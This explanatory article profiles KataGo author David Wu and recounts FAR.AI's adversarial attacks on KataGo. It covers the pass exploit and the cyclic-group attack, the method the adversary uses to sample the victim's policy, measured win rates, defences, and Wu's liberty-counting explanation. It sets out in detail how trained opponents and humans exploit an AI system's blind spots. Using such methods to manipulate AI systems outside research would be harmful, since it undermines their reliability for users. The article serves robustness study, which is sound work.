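# David J. Wu (lightvector) on the adversarial attacks against KataGo

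## David Wu's work before the attacks: KataGo and Diplomacy

David J. Wu, known online as lightvector, is an American programmer and the author of KataGo, a free and open-source program that plays the board game Go better than nearly all humans. In 2022, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and partner universities trained programs that beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs. Wu responded publicly, proposed an explanation for the weakness and changed KataGo's training to reduce it. By then he had been writing game-playing programs for well over a decade.

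Wu's first prominent game-playing program played Arimaa, a game that the computer engineer Omar Syed invented in 2002 to be easy for people to learn with a chess set but hard for computers to play well. A turn in Arimaa consists of up to four steps, so a player has about 17,000 legal moves on average. Wu came across the game as a Harvard student and first entered a program in its yearly human-against-computer contest in 2008, according to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*. Human players won that contest every year from 2004 until 2015, when his program bot_Sharp beat three of them by seven games to two and won the $12,000 prize. Following the design of strong chess programs, Sharp searched many moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula Wu engineered by hand. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu credited its sudden rise to better search and evaluation, and thought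 some luck had probably helped.

Wu worked for the trading firm Jane Street when he began KataGo, and the firm supplied the computing power for the first training runs. The program came out in February 2019. By December 2021 he was publishing from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, where he worked on the game Diplomacy. His current employer is unclear. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, he says he has moved on to other things and mostly just maintains KataGo, typically for an hour or two a week, but he names no employer. Chessprogramming Wiki's *David J. Wu* places him in the financial industry, which may only describe his Jane Street years.

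Wu writes under several names, and the evidence for them varies. Lightvector is certainly his, since his Arimaa and KataGo papers both list an e-mail address with that name, and an interviewee in Lantz's *Go Lives* gives it as the one he posts under most. On the forum of the Online Go Server (OGS), he is hexahedron. As lightvector, he once linked readers of another Go forum to a discussion there, and the link ends in "hexahedron". On LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI, he writes as polytope, and one of his comments under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* begins "KataGo author here". The evidence is weakest for the Reddit name icosaplex. It fits with his other geometric names, and his Arimaa paper is on a website named after the icosahedron, but this doesn't prove that the account is his.

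### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. An empty point next to a group is a liberty. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and a pair side by side has six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board.

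A group is permanently safe if it has two separate eyes, which are empty spaces it encloses. If it has only one, the opponent can fill every liberty outside the eye and then play inside it to capture the group. Two eyes prevent this because the opponent would have to fill both in a single move. An eye is false if the stones around it are not securely connected, so that the opponent can threaten to capture some of them until their owner has to fill the eye to save them. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives the usual rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points at its corners. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, a capturing race begins, and the number of liberties on each side largely decides it.

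Distant parts of the board also affect each other through ko, a situation in which the two sides could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The rules forbid an immediate recapture that repeats the position, so to retake the stone a player must first move elsewhere, preferably with a threat that the opponent has to answer.

A player may pass, and consecutive passes end the game. In the scoring that KataGo trained with, a player scores one point for each intersection they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, also receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. The ruleset was Tromp-Taylor, a short, formal version of the rules that suits computers. Wu altered it so that a player does not have to capture stones stranded inside provably safe territory.

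### How KataGo learns

KataGo starts from random play and trains without human games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, took the basic method from AlphaZero, a program DeepMind had built two years earlier. The method is a loop centred on a neural network.

The network takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being a good one, and the value estimates each player's chance of winning. Both outputs are useless before the network is trained.

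A tree search then improves on these guesses. It works in playouts, each of which begins at the current position, follows a line of moves, and stops on reaching a position that the search has not yet examined. The search adds this position to its tree, and the network's value for it flows back to every move along the path. The number of positions that the search examines before choosing a move is its number of visits, so more visits mean more thinking. At each fork in the tree the search follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

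score = V + 1.1 × P × √(all playouts so far) / (1 + playouts of this move)

Here V is the average value the search has found after the move, and P is the policy's probability for it. Suppose that after 100 playouts the favourite move has P = 0.6, V = 0.10 and 96 playouts, while a neglected one has P = 0.05, V = 0.08 and only 4. The favourite scores about 0.17 and the neglected move 0.19, so the next playout goes to the neglected move. If its value stays high, it will get more playouts. If not, the search returns to the favourite. The search will hardly ever try a move to which the policy gives almost no probability, so KataGo mixes random noise into the policy at the root of the tree, with a weight of one quarter.

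After the search, most playouts have usually gone to the best move it found. Their distribution is a better policy than the one the network started with, since it includes the results of looking ahead. KataGo plays whole games against itself this way and stores the positions, the playout distributions and the final results. Training then adjusts the network to reduce an error of roughly this form:

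error = −1.5 × log(probability given to the actual result) − Σ π(m) × log(π̂(m))

The sum runs over all moves m, where π is the share of playouts that the search gave to a move and π̂ is the network's probability for it. Another small term keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. If the search spent 70 percent of its playouts on a move that the network had given a probability of 20 percent, training raises that probability towards 70 percent. A new network has to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one before it replaces it. It then guides a stronger search, which produces better games to learn from. This whole process is called self-play, and Wu named KataGo after the kata of martial arts, sequences of movements that a student practises without an opponent.

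### Saving computation

AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for several days, or about 41 chip-years. Wu told Go Magic he thought DeepMind had deliberately kept its method simple to show how much the method could do unaided, leaving many easy improvements for others to make. To measure the effect of his own additions, he repeated about two days of training with one component removed each time and compared how long each run took to reach the same strength.

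Playout cap randomization addresses a conflict between training the policy and training the value. A game provides hundreds of training examples for the policy but only one result for the value, so the value would learn best from many quick games. The policy needs deep searches, because the result of a shallow search barely differs from the policy it started with. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a random quarter of turns and a fast one on the rest, and it trains only on the full searches. The caps were 600 and 100 positions at first, and later 1,000 and 200. The first pair averages about 225 positions a turn, so the same amount of computing produces more than twice as many games as running a full search every turn. Random caps beat all five fixed caps that Wu tried, and training without them took about 1.37 times as long.

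The search can also neglect good moves that look bad at first. Noise may lead it to try such a move once, but a poor first value will then stop it from trying the move again. KataGo therefore gives every move that has received any playouts a minimum number of them, equal to √(2 × P × all playouts so far), where P is the move's probability. For a move with a probability of 2 percent and 600 playouts in total, the minimum is about five. Most of these moves really are bad, however, and the network should not learn to imitate the playouts wasted on them. So before KataGo stores the distribution, it subtracts the forced playouts that the ordinary formula would not have chosen, and it drops any move left with a single playout. Wu calls this policy target pruning. It separates how widely the program explores from what the network learns from that exploration, which AlphaZero had tied together. Without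 forced playouts and pruning, training took 1.25 times as long.

Global pooling changes the network itself. In each layer of AlphaZero's network, a point on the board receives information only from nearby points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. KataGo adds layers that take averages and maximums over the whole board and feed them back to every point. Whole-board information matters in a ko fight, where a player needs to know what threats exist in the far corner, and in judging who is ahead, since a player with a lead prefers simple moves. Leaving out global pooling slowed training by a factor of 1.60.

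The largest single gain, 1.65, came from training the network to predict who will own each point at the end of the game and what the score will be, as well as who will win. Suppose a player loses because of a misjudged fight in one corner. The result alone does not show where the error was, so the network can only learn this over many games. The ownership prediction is wrong in exactly that corner, so training corrects the network's judgment there. Wu draws the general heuristic that when an outcome is made up of smaller events, predicting those events is likely to help.

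He also had the network predict the opponent's reply (1.30). Another addition gave it some ready-made Go knowledge and slightly changed how games end (1.55). The ready-made inputs include a mark on each stone with one, two or three liberties, but the network has to work out higher counts itself.

The factors multiply to about 9, but the full comparison with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, showed a reduction in computation of about 50 times. ELF had used 2,000 V100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 13 to 14 days, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed its strength after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs of the same type, about 1.4 GPU-years, having played 4.2 million games against itself. It won all three of its 400-game matches against ELF, with 239 to 254 wins in each. Wu suspects that the factor of 9 is too low, because the effects of several methods were still growing when the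 short runs ended, and he attributes part of the remaining difference to engineering. The individual gains are well supported, but a good part of the fiftyfold reduction has no precise explanation.

Later in 2019 Wu applied the same training methods to a single position, Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. It is often called the hardest Go problem ever composed, and existing programs failed at it almost completely. In a post on the Jane Street blog, Wu described a week of extra training on 28 GPUs in which about 70 percent of self-play games began from the problem or variations of it. The program had no information about which moves people thought best, but it rediscovered most of the surprising human moves and proposed a few new ones, which turned a supposed three-point win for Black into a win for White by one or two points. Wu also mentioned large fights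 and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman Go programs, and asked whether there was a more general remedy than training on problems one at a time.

Since those first runs, KataGo's training has moved to volunteers' computers. Wu told Go Magic that building the system that let them take part is probably his proudest achievement.

### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

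At Meta, Wu worked on Diplomacy, a game in which self-play fails for a different reason than in Go. Seven players compete for a map of Europe, write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and can hardly make progress without allies. In a two-player game with one winner, such as Go, any real training run leaves rare positions unlearned, but with unlimited computing self-play would approach a strategy that no opponent can beat. Games that involve cooperation lack even this theoretical guarantee, because players can cooperate by many different conventions, and a program trained only against itself may settle on some that no human shares.

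The remedy of Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, was to hold the search near human play. One network learns from records of human games how likely people are to choose each move. The search then makes a move's probability proportional to

human probability × exp(value / λ)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. Take two moves, A, which people choose 80 percent of the time, and B, which they choose 20 percent of the time but which is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, B rises only to about 22 percent. With λ = 0.1 it reaches 40 percent, and with λ = 0.02 it reaches 97. Wu led the paper's experiments in chess and Go, where a search with a well-chosen pull predicted human moves better than imitation alone and also played better.

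Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added the same pull toward human play to self-play training. They tested two resulting agents in 200 games with 62 people, in which players could not talk to each other. The agents placed first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, while DORA, which had learned from self-play alone, placed 32nd. The new agents' average scores were 26 and 27 percent, far above DORA's 13 percent, and an equal share would be about 14 percent. The error margins are too wide to show that the new agents surpass the best humans.

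CICERO added conversation by combining this kind of planning with a language model that negotiated in writing. Wu was among the equal contributors to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, in which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described the system. They entered it anonymously in 40 online games between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 percent, against 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once.

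## The passing exploit and Wu's reply, November 2022

The attack on KataGo grew out of a board position that the researcher Michael Dennis constructed by hand. Black can win simply by connecting two separate groups whenever White plays between them, but one missed reply loses the game. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 percent of the time. The position was unlikely to come up in a real game, but it inspired Dennis and his colleagues to try the harder task of building a program that could steer KataGo into a blunder from an empty board. In November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* that their program won over 99 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, although a human amateur could easily beat the program.

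### How the adversary learns

The researchers call such a program an adversary and its opponent the victim. Training differs from self-play in that the victim is a finished KataGo network that never changes, and the adversary trains only on its own turns. Only results against the victim count, so training pushes the adversary towards whatever beats that one opponent.

The adversary also searches differently. An ordinary Go search uses one network to choose moves for both sides, which amounts to assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a reply from the policy. Suppose that policy gives a terrible reply a probability of 90 percent and the correct one 10 percent. An ordinary search would soon settle on the correct reply and abandon the line. The adversary's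 search samples the terrible reply about nine times out of ten, so it rates the line as excellent and the adversary plays it.

This model of KataGo is exact only if KataGo plays directly from its policy, without searching. For opponents that search, the researchers wrote another version that runs a full KataGo search at every KataGo turn inside the adversary's own search. This version predicts KataGo's replies better but needs far more computation.

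The adversary's small network needs about a fiftieth of the computation per position that the largest victim's does. The adversary first trained against an older KataGo network and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. The last of the six victims was the newest KataGo network with a reliable rating, which the researchers called Latest. None of the six used search. Training took about 92,000 games and 20 GPU-days, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train Latest.

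### The pass attack

FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the adversary takes a small territory in one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and places weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and wins on the count.

Under Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty region that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player. Human players first agree which stones could not escape capture, remove them and then count.

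Suppose that Black is the adversary and White is KataGo, on a full board of 361 points. Black has 69 stones in a corner, where they enclose 20 empty points. White has 69 stones and has walled off the rest of the board, which contains 202 connected empty points and one stray black stone. Both players now pass. With the komi of 6.5 that the researchers used, the scores are:

| Counting method | Black | White |
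|---|---|---|
| Human players, after removing the stray stone | 69 + 20 = 89 | 69 + 202 + 1 + 6.5 = 278.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor | 69 + 20 + 1 = 90 | 69 + 6.5 = 75.5 |

White loses 203 points and the game because of the stray stone. Wu's exception for provably safe territory applies only when the surrounding groups are pass-alive, which means that the opponent could not capture them no matter how many moves it played in a row. White's wall is not yet pass-alive, so the exception does not help White here.

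In a sample of 250 games that the adversary played against Latest without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. It did not pass in the other three, and won them. After its last move it always put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent, and on average it predicted a win by 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network put its own chance of winning at 98.6 percent, which was almost exactly right. A neural network can evidently learn to judge these positions, and the researchers conjectured that KataGo's network failed because the positions were so unlike those in its self-play games.

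### Whether the win was a technicality

Many Go players did not accept this as a win. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server's forum, one player objected that the researchers had beaten the ruleset, not KataGo. Another pointed out that all the server's rulesets let players remove dead stones before counting, so the trick should not work there. A former moderator recalled that a couple of years earlier, a cheat had used several accounts to exploit a bot that could be provoked into passing too soon. The moderator shut down the affected bots, and they returned after a few days with a fairly easy fix.

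Some critics suspected that KataGo was passing as a courtesy. It has an option to pass once a game is practically over, as people do, but the researchers had switched this off. They also replied that KataGo had trained on the rules under which it was losing. Its training varies the rules from game to game and gives the network the current rules as an input, and no ruleset was more common than the modified Tromp-Taylor rules. Wu told them privately that these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 percent including variants whose differences should not matter here.

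This refutes the claim that KataGo was playing a different game. One could still make the milder objection that KataGo had the rule available but probably encountered few positions where an early pass would be so damaging. On this view, the attack found a real gap in the network's judgment, but the gap hardly matters to the people who use KataGo.

The researchers wrote a program that plays random moves near the edge of the board. As White, it won 45 percent of its games against Latest playing without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to a program that played entirely at random. Both networks were much harder to exploit when they searched with four visits.

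### How much search stops the attack

With even a few visits, KataGo examines what could follow a pass. If a playout tries the opponent passing in reply, the game ends, and the search uses the actual result, a loss, instead of the network's mistaken estimate. A very small search can still miss this if the policy gives the opponent's pass too little probability.

The researchers' early figures suggested that the attack could work even when KataGo used a fair amount of search. In one workshop abstract, Wang and colleagues reported winning over 80 percent of games against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman", while another abstract put the figure at over 50 percent. An early abstract quoted in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* gives the 80 percent figure for KataGo at 64 visits, which the researchers considered comparable to the best human players.

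The version they presented in 2023 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has much lower figures. The ordinary adversary won 15.3 percent of its games against KataGo with eight visits, and giving the adversary more search did not help. The adversary that simulates KataGo's search won 87.8 percent at eight visits, but only 8 percent at 16. Neither adversary could exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits.

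Wu had doubted the early results. On a Discord server for computer Go, he reported that the published positions raised the network's probability of passing, but he could not get KataGo to pass in them with even a tiny amount of search. The researchers had used a modified copy of an older KataGo version, and either the modifications or the version might have explained the discrepancy. According to another member of the server, Wu also found it quite plausible that KataGo's own code for playing matches against itself had a bug.

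The researchers' list of changes to the paper says that they repeated the tests of the pass attack "with configurations more similar to those used in actual match-play", and that the attack did far worse. The list does not mention a bug. The new results support Wu's suspicion that something in the original set-up had favoured the attack, but they do not identify the cause. Wu's own finding was slightly too optimistic, since the adversary could still win at eight visits.

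KataGo's developers later changed how its search handles passing. The release notes for *Various bugfixes for search and training* list a change that makes the search better at distinguishing rules that require players to capture dead stones from rules that do not. According to the notes, the change was prompted by an oddity discovered only a week or two before that release, so it probably does not explain the dispute in November.

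### Wu's reply on Reddit

Wu gave a broader assessment on Reddit, if the icosaplex account is his. He called the research good and interesting but objected to the term "near-superhuman". In his view, the term might fit KataGo with 64 visits in normal games, but not in positions far from those it had trained on.

The researchers' estimates of KataGo's strength depend on this difference. They used rankings from an online server and a chain of comparisons. ELF OpenGo had beaten top professionals, an early KataGo network was slightly stronger than ELF, and games between that network and Latest placed Latest on the same scale. By this estimate, Latest without search is about as strong as a weak professional, and beyond 128 visits it is superhuman.

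Such a chain assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. The adversary is a counterexample. It beats KataGo playing without search, which beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary. Wu's objection therefore seems right. A rating from ordinary games is poor evidence of how well KataGo plays once an opponent has led it into unusual positions.

Wu also gave examples of the same failure occurring without an adversary. One is the flying dagger, a family of very complicated corner openings associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. In some variations, a player must find an unusual move to avoid falling behind, but the policy may assign it too little probability for the search to try it. KataGo's developers addressed this by adding a large collection of the variations directly to its training. Other programs still play some of them badly.

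His other examples were tactics that programs miss even though professionals see them. The researchers later described several cases, drawing largely on discussions with him. One is the ladder, in which a player chases a group diagonally across the board. Beginners learn to read ladders because each side has only one useful move at every step, but the outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Programs sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of playouts. KataGo largely avoids this because hand-written code works out the ladders and gives the network the result. Programs have also failed to notice that a player could capture a very large group on the next move, which an intermediate player would have seen easily.

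Wu concluded from such cases that AlphaZero-style training produces superhuman play only in positions like those that self-play explores. He also asked whether more training would fix these flaws. He thought a program would probably need some form of search during play to be robust in general. Search works out consequences in the current position, so it can correct the network in positions that training has not prepared it for.

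The pass attack fits this argument well, since a few dozen visits are enough to stop it. Wu's other examples fit less well, because thousands of playouts may not be enough to read a ladder, and in the flying dagger the network's bad guesses also misdirect the search. These examples support his point about training more strongly than they support the idea that KataGo's existing kind of search is a remedy.

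Gleave, who managed the project and wrote most of the paper, also had reason to take the idea seriously. The preprint called for better attacks on programs that search. Discover Magazine's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* quotes the preprint's conclusion that if no such attacks exist, "search may be a viable defense against adversaries".

Another critic wrote on Twitter that the basic finding was already textbook knowledge, because research on multi-agent systems had long shown that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The researchers replied that most machine-learning experts they had asked expected the attack to fail. They considered KataGo a demanding test because many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 and, as far as they knew, nobody had found these weaknesses.

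### The passing defence

To check that passing caused the defeats, the researchers changed KataGo's code. After each search, the new code allows a pass only when KataGo has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. It also forbids moves inside that territory, because KataGo might otherwise fill its own eyes and lose the groups around them. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version.

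The defence makes KataGo keep playing long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents, and it depends on hand-written knowledge of Go. It also creates a new weakness in seki, a standoff in which opposing groups share liberties and whoever moves first loses their own stones, so the right decision is often to pass. In one position the researchers examined, the normal KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the defended version has to move, loses its stones in the corner and loses the game by 25.5 points. The researchers discovered this weakness when a new adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly.

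The researchers also wanted the defence to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick. FAR AI reports that training against the defended KataGo led to a different attack that worked even when KataGo searched heavily.

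## The attack on ring-shaped groups and Wu's explanation, 2022–2023

The new attack targets a cyclic group, a large group that connects back to itself in a ring. The attacking program leads KataGo to build such a group, surrounds it, and captures it while KataGo still predicts an easy win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) named this program the cyclic adversary in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at a setting far stronger than any human.

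### One game from start to finish

*Game analysis*, a page on the researchers' website, follows a game between the adversary, playing White, and KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits and the passing defence. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, wrote the analysis. White's opening was so poor that by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 percent. At move 20, White started a small group in one quarter of the board that most players would consider dead. Elsewhere it played near the edges and left the centre to Black. The researchers suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is less likely to answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

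KataGo, playing Black, surrounded the small group with stones that linked up into a ring. From move 74, White began to surround the ring in turn, with help from its supposedly dead stones. This took more than 100 moves, and until White's move 189 Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. KataGo did not find the saving moves, though according to Pelrine someone who had played Go for only a few months might have. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

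In most of the games it loses this way, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. In some games the estimate fluctuates sharply. In one game at 4,096 visits, the estimate during a ko fight was 91 percent at move 248, below 1 percent at move 250 and above 99 percent at move 254. The adversary captured the ring at move 273.

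### Win rates and the effect of search

The researchers trained this adversary as they had the pass-attack adversary, but against KataGo with the passing defence. They raised KataGo's search in steps, from none to 131,072 visits. Training took about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14 percent of the computation used to train Latest, the KataGo network under attack. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent as much computation as Latest, won 94 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

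The table shows the finished adversary's results against KataGo without the passing defence, and against two other strong programs it had not trained against. In its games against KataGo, the adversary searched only 600 positions a move.

| Opponent | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
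| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

The 72 percent figure comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. It is still remarkable, since a single move at 10 million visits takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The games are rarely close. In the eight games at this setting on the researchers' page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes.

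The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it for a month on the Go server KGS, where it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

These results bear on Wu's suggestion in November that a program would probably need search during play to be robust. Search does help. The researchers picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight. But when the adversary trained against deeper searches, it learned to set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the last chance to save the ring came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. The researchers also took five positions from games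 that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and let it search with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. No practical amount of search stops this attack, although 32 visits had been enough to stop the pass attack.

### Pelrine's wins

Pelrine then learned to carry out the attack himself. He is one level below the top amateur rank, according to American Go E-Journal's *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023), which relayed a Financial Times report. He studied the adversary's game records beforehand and played the games without computer help.

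*Human games*, on the researchers' website, lists his results. He beat KataGo at 100,000 visits when it was running a network that Wu had recently trained for a tournament and that should be at least as strong as Latest. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest bot on the server at the time and had no connection with the researchers. He lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the bot had enough points elsewhere.

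Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board at the start. A professional given nine would almost never lose to anyone. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded the bot's ring by move 141, but his encirclement had many gaps. The bot could easily have made a safe shape inside it or captured some of the surrounding stones. It did neither, lost the ring and resigned.

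Pelrine's method follows the adversary's. He sets up a small group for the program to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, and secures the capture before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Less skilled players may manage it too. In February 2023, RobertJasiek shared the news in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19. Another member replied that a 5-kyu player, many ranks below Pelrine, had reported a successful attempt two months earlier.

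### How Wu explains the mistake

The researchers did not know about this weakness until they had trained the adversary. Wu did, and he had a hypothesis about its cause.

KataGo's network is convolutional, like those of the other programs Wu had tested. Apart from global pooling, information moves across the board only between neighbouring points, one point per layer, which Wu compared to a game of telephone. Global pooling spreads information faster, but it does not show which liberties belong to which group.

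Wu thinks a network trained under these conditions could easily learn to count liberties by passing running totals along a group. Suppose a total of three reaches a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own to the north. The total continuing west is then four. Other totals travel in the opposite direction. If the group is a chain, or branches like a tree, every total reaches an end, and combining the totals from each direction gives the right count.

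Suppose a group of 20 stones has 5 liberties, and a running count of them passes from stone to stone in one direction for up to 60 steps. In an open chain, the count reaches the end in at most 19 steps and stops at 5. A ring has no end, so 60 steps make three full laps, each liberty is counted three times, and the total is 15. If this group is in a capturing race against stones with 8 liberties, it needs help immediately, but with a count of 15 it would seem perfectly safe and KataGo would play elsewhere. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has shown that KataGo contains exactly this counter.

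The late collapse fits this account reasonably well, because once a ring is down to three liberties, KataGo's inputs include the true number and the network no longer depends on its own count. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and such rings occur in every game.

Wu also answered readers who found it strange that a program this strong had not learned such a basic concept. He distinguished two "abstractions" that a network could learn. One is the real definition, the number of different empty points next to the group. The other is the total from walking along the group in every direction and adding up the liberties. The definition is more elegant mathematically, but the walk is easier to compute because the network does not have to remember which points it has already counted. Programmers make the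 same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connected points and forget to mark the ones already visited, which works on trees but fails on loops.

Self-play puts little pressure on the network to learn the harder method. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of natural games. He said that in top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. In another forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, he added that many rings are safe anyway. An eye that would be false in an ordinary group can be real in a ring, because the stones on either side of it also connect around the rest of the ring. Go players call such a group a two-headed dragon. The faulty count therefore often gives the right answer by luck.

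### The evidence for it

RobertJasiek doubted that Wu could know any of this and asked whether Wu had examined the network's internals or was merely guessing from its behaviour. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" and then set out his reasons.

Wu's main evidence came from editing positions. He added and removed liberties, filled in eyes, and made or broke connections, then checked whether KataGo's ownership prediction showed each group surviving. The large error appeared when he added the connection that closed a ring, but not when one group surrounded another without linking back to itself.

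The researchers' experiments support Wu's explanation. They changed the colour of one or two stones, or moved a stone by one point, so that a ring was no longer complete. In a position they had built by hand, this did not change the score, any group's liberties or the best next moves, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards completely differently. The researchers also compared the activations, the numbers a network computes in each layer. In layer 26, breaking a ring changed two or three sets of these numbers across the whole board, but moving a stone in an already broken ring did not.

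This is strong evidence that the ring itself triggers the error, but weaker evidence for repeated counting, because a network could misjudge rings in some other way. Wu allowed for this when he wrote that networks learn "one wrong algorithm or another", and that the repeated count might involve eyes as well as liberties. An older experiment by Wu supports the idea that such information travels step by step. He had trained small networks with too few layers for information to cross the board, and gave them large groups with two eyes. The networks predicted that stones near the eyes would survive, but their predictions became uncertain for stones in the same group beyond a certain distance.

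Wu had also tested ELF, Leela Zero and, he thought, MiniGo, another reproduction of AlphaZero, in about 2020 or 2021. All of them misjudged cyclic groups in the same way, so a bug in KataGo is an unlikely explanation. But all these programs combined self-play with convolutional networks, so the tests cannot show which of the two is responsible.

In early 2023, Wu said he was over 70 percent confident that the main reasons for the error were the structure of convolutional networks and the rarity of rings in training. He expected that some of the details of this explanation might be wrong.

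One reader objected that repeated counting could not fully explain the error, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu thought this supported his view. KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so he reasoned that the ring must matter. He had also found that the error occurred whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the group inside. This answers the objection, though it is again better evidence of what triggers the error than of how the network computes it.

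About 40 percent of the way through its training, the adversary was already beating KataGo without search by luring it into building a large group with few liberties. The adversary surrounded this group with ko fights and with single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and lose both on the next move. Most of these groups were not rings, so Wu's hypothesis does not explain why KataGo misjudged them. But this method almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary did not become dangerous to an opponent using search until it started attacking ring-shaped groups.

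### Other programs and the role of self-play

The adversary won few games against Leela Zero and ELF, but it won them by capturing rings, which suggests that these programs misjudge rings too. Wang pointed out that a player who won even 3.5 percent of games against the best human would rank among the world's top 250, and the adversary loses to weak amateurs. He also cited a video in which two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, appeared to misjudge cyclic positions, although the video alone did not show that an opponent could force such positions in a game.

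Wu attributed the low win rates to the adversary's narrow training. A program that is far ahead has many moves that seem almost equally good, and different programs choose differently among them. The adversary had learned KataGo's habits and relied on them. Leela Zero might save its ring by chance, without detecting the danger. According to Wu, the adversary also often wasted winning positions, because KataGo had punished its mistakes too rarely for it to learn to avoid them. Human players who used the attack were more careful to close off every escape once they were winning.

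The test conditions made this worse, since the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it was playing another program. Pelrine's six wins in nine games against Leela Zero are good evidence for Wu's account, because they show that an opponent who did not depend on KataGo's habits could exploit the weakness.

The rival explanation, which a critic had already raised about the pass attack, is that self-play itself is at fault. Wang considered it an open question whether convolutional networks or AlphaZero-style training caused the weakness. Wu's hypothesis involves both, because the network learns a poor method of counting and self-play produces too few ring-shaped groups to correct it.

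The researchers trained convolutional networks in which each layer takes in a larger area of the board, and the problem did not improve. This is only weak evidence against Wu's explanation, because they trained the networks on old KataGo games, and such networks can still pass a total around a ring, in larger steps. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, would do better. FAR AI later trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, and it was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so convolution cannot be the only cause.

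## Wu's training fix and the tests it faced, December 2022 to 2026

In November 2022, Wu apparently asked in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* whether Go programs shared a weakness of programs that label pictures. The post's content suggests that he wrote it, but its authorship is not certain. Faint patterns of noise can fool picture-labeling programs, and training on those patterns protects a program against them but leaves it just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. Later attacks on KataGo would help to answer whether the same was true in Go. The post expressed cautious hope because every attack so far belonged to a category that people could name, such as passing too early or ring-shaped groups. A program might therefore learn the categories one by one until no obvious ones were left. The network would need only a roughly correct idea of each, because search could fill in the rest.

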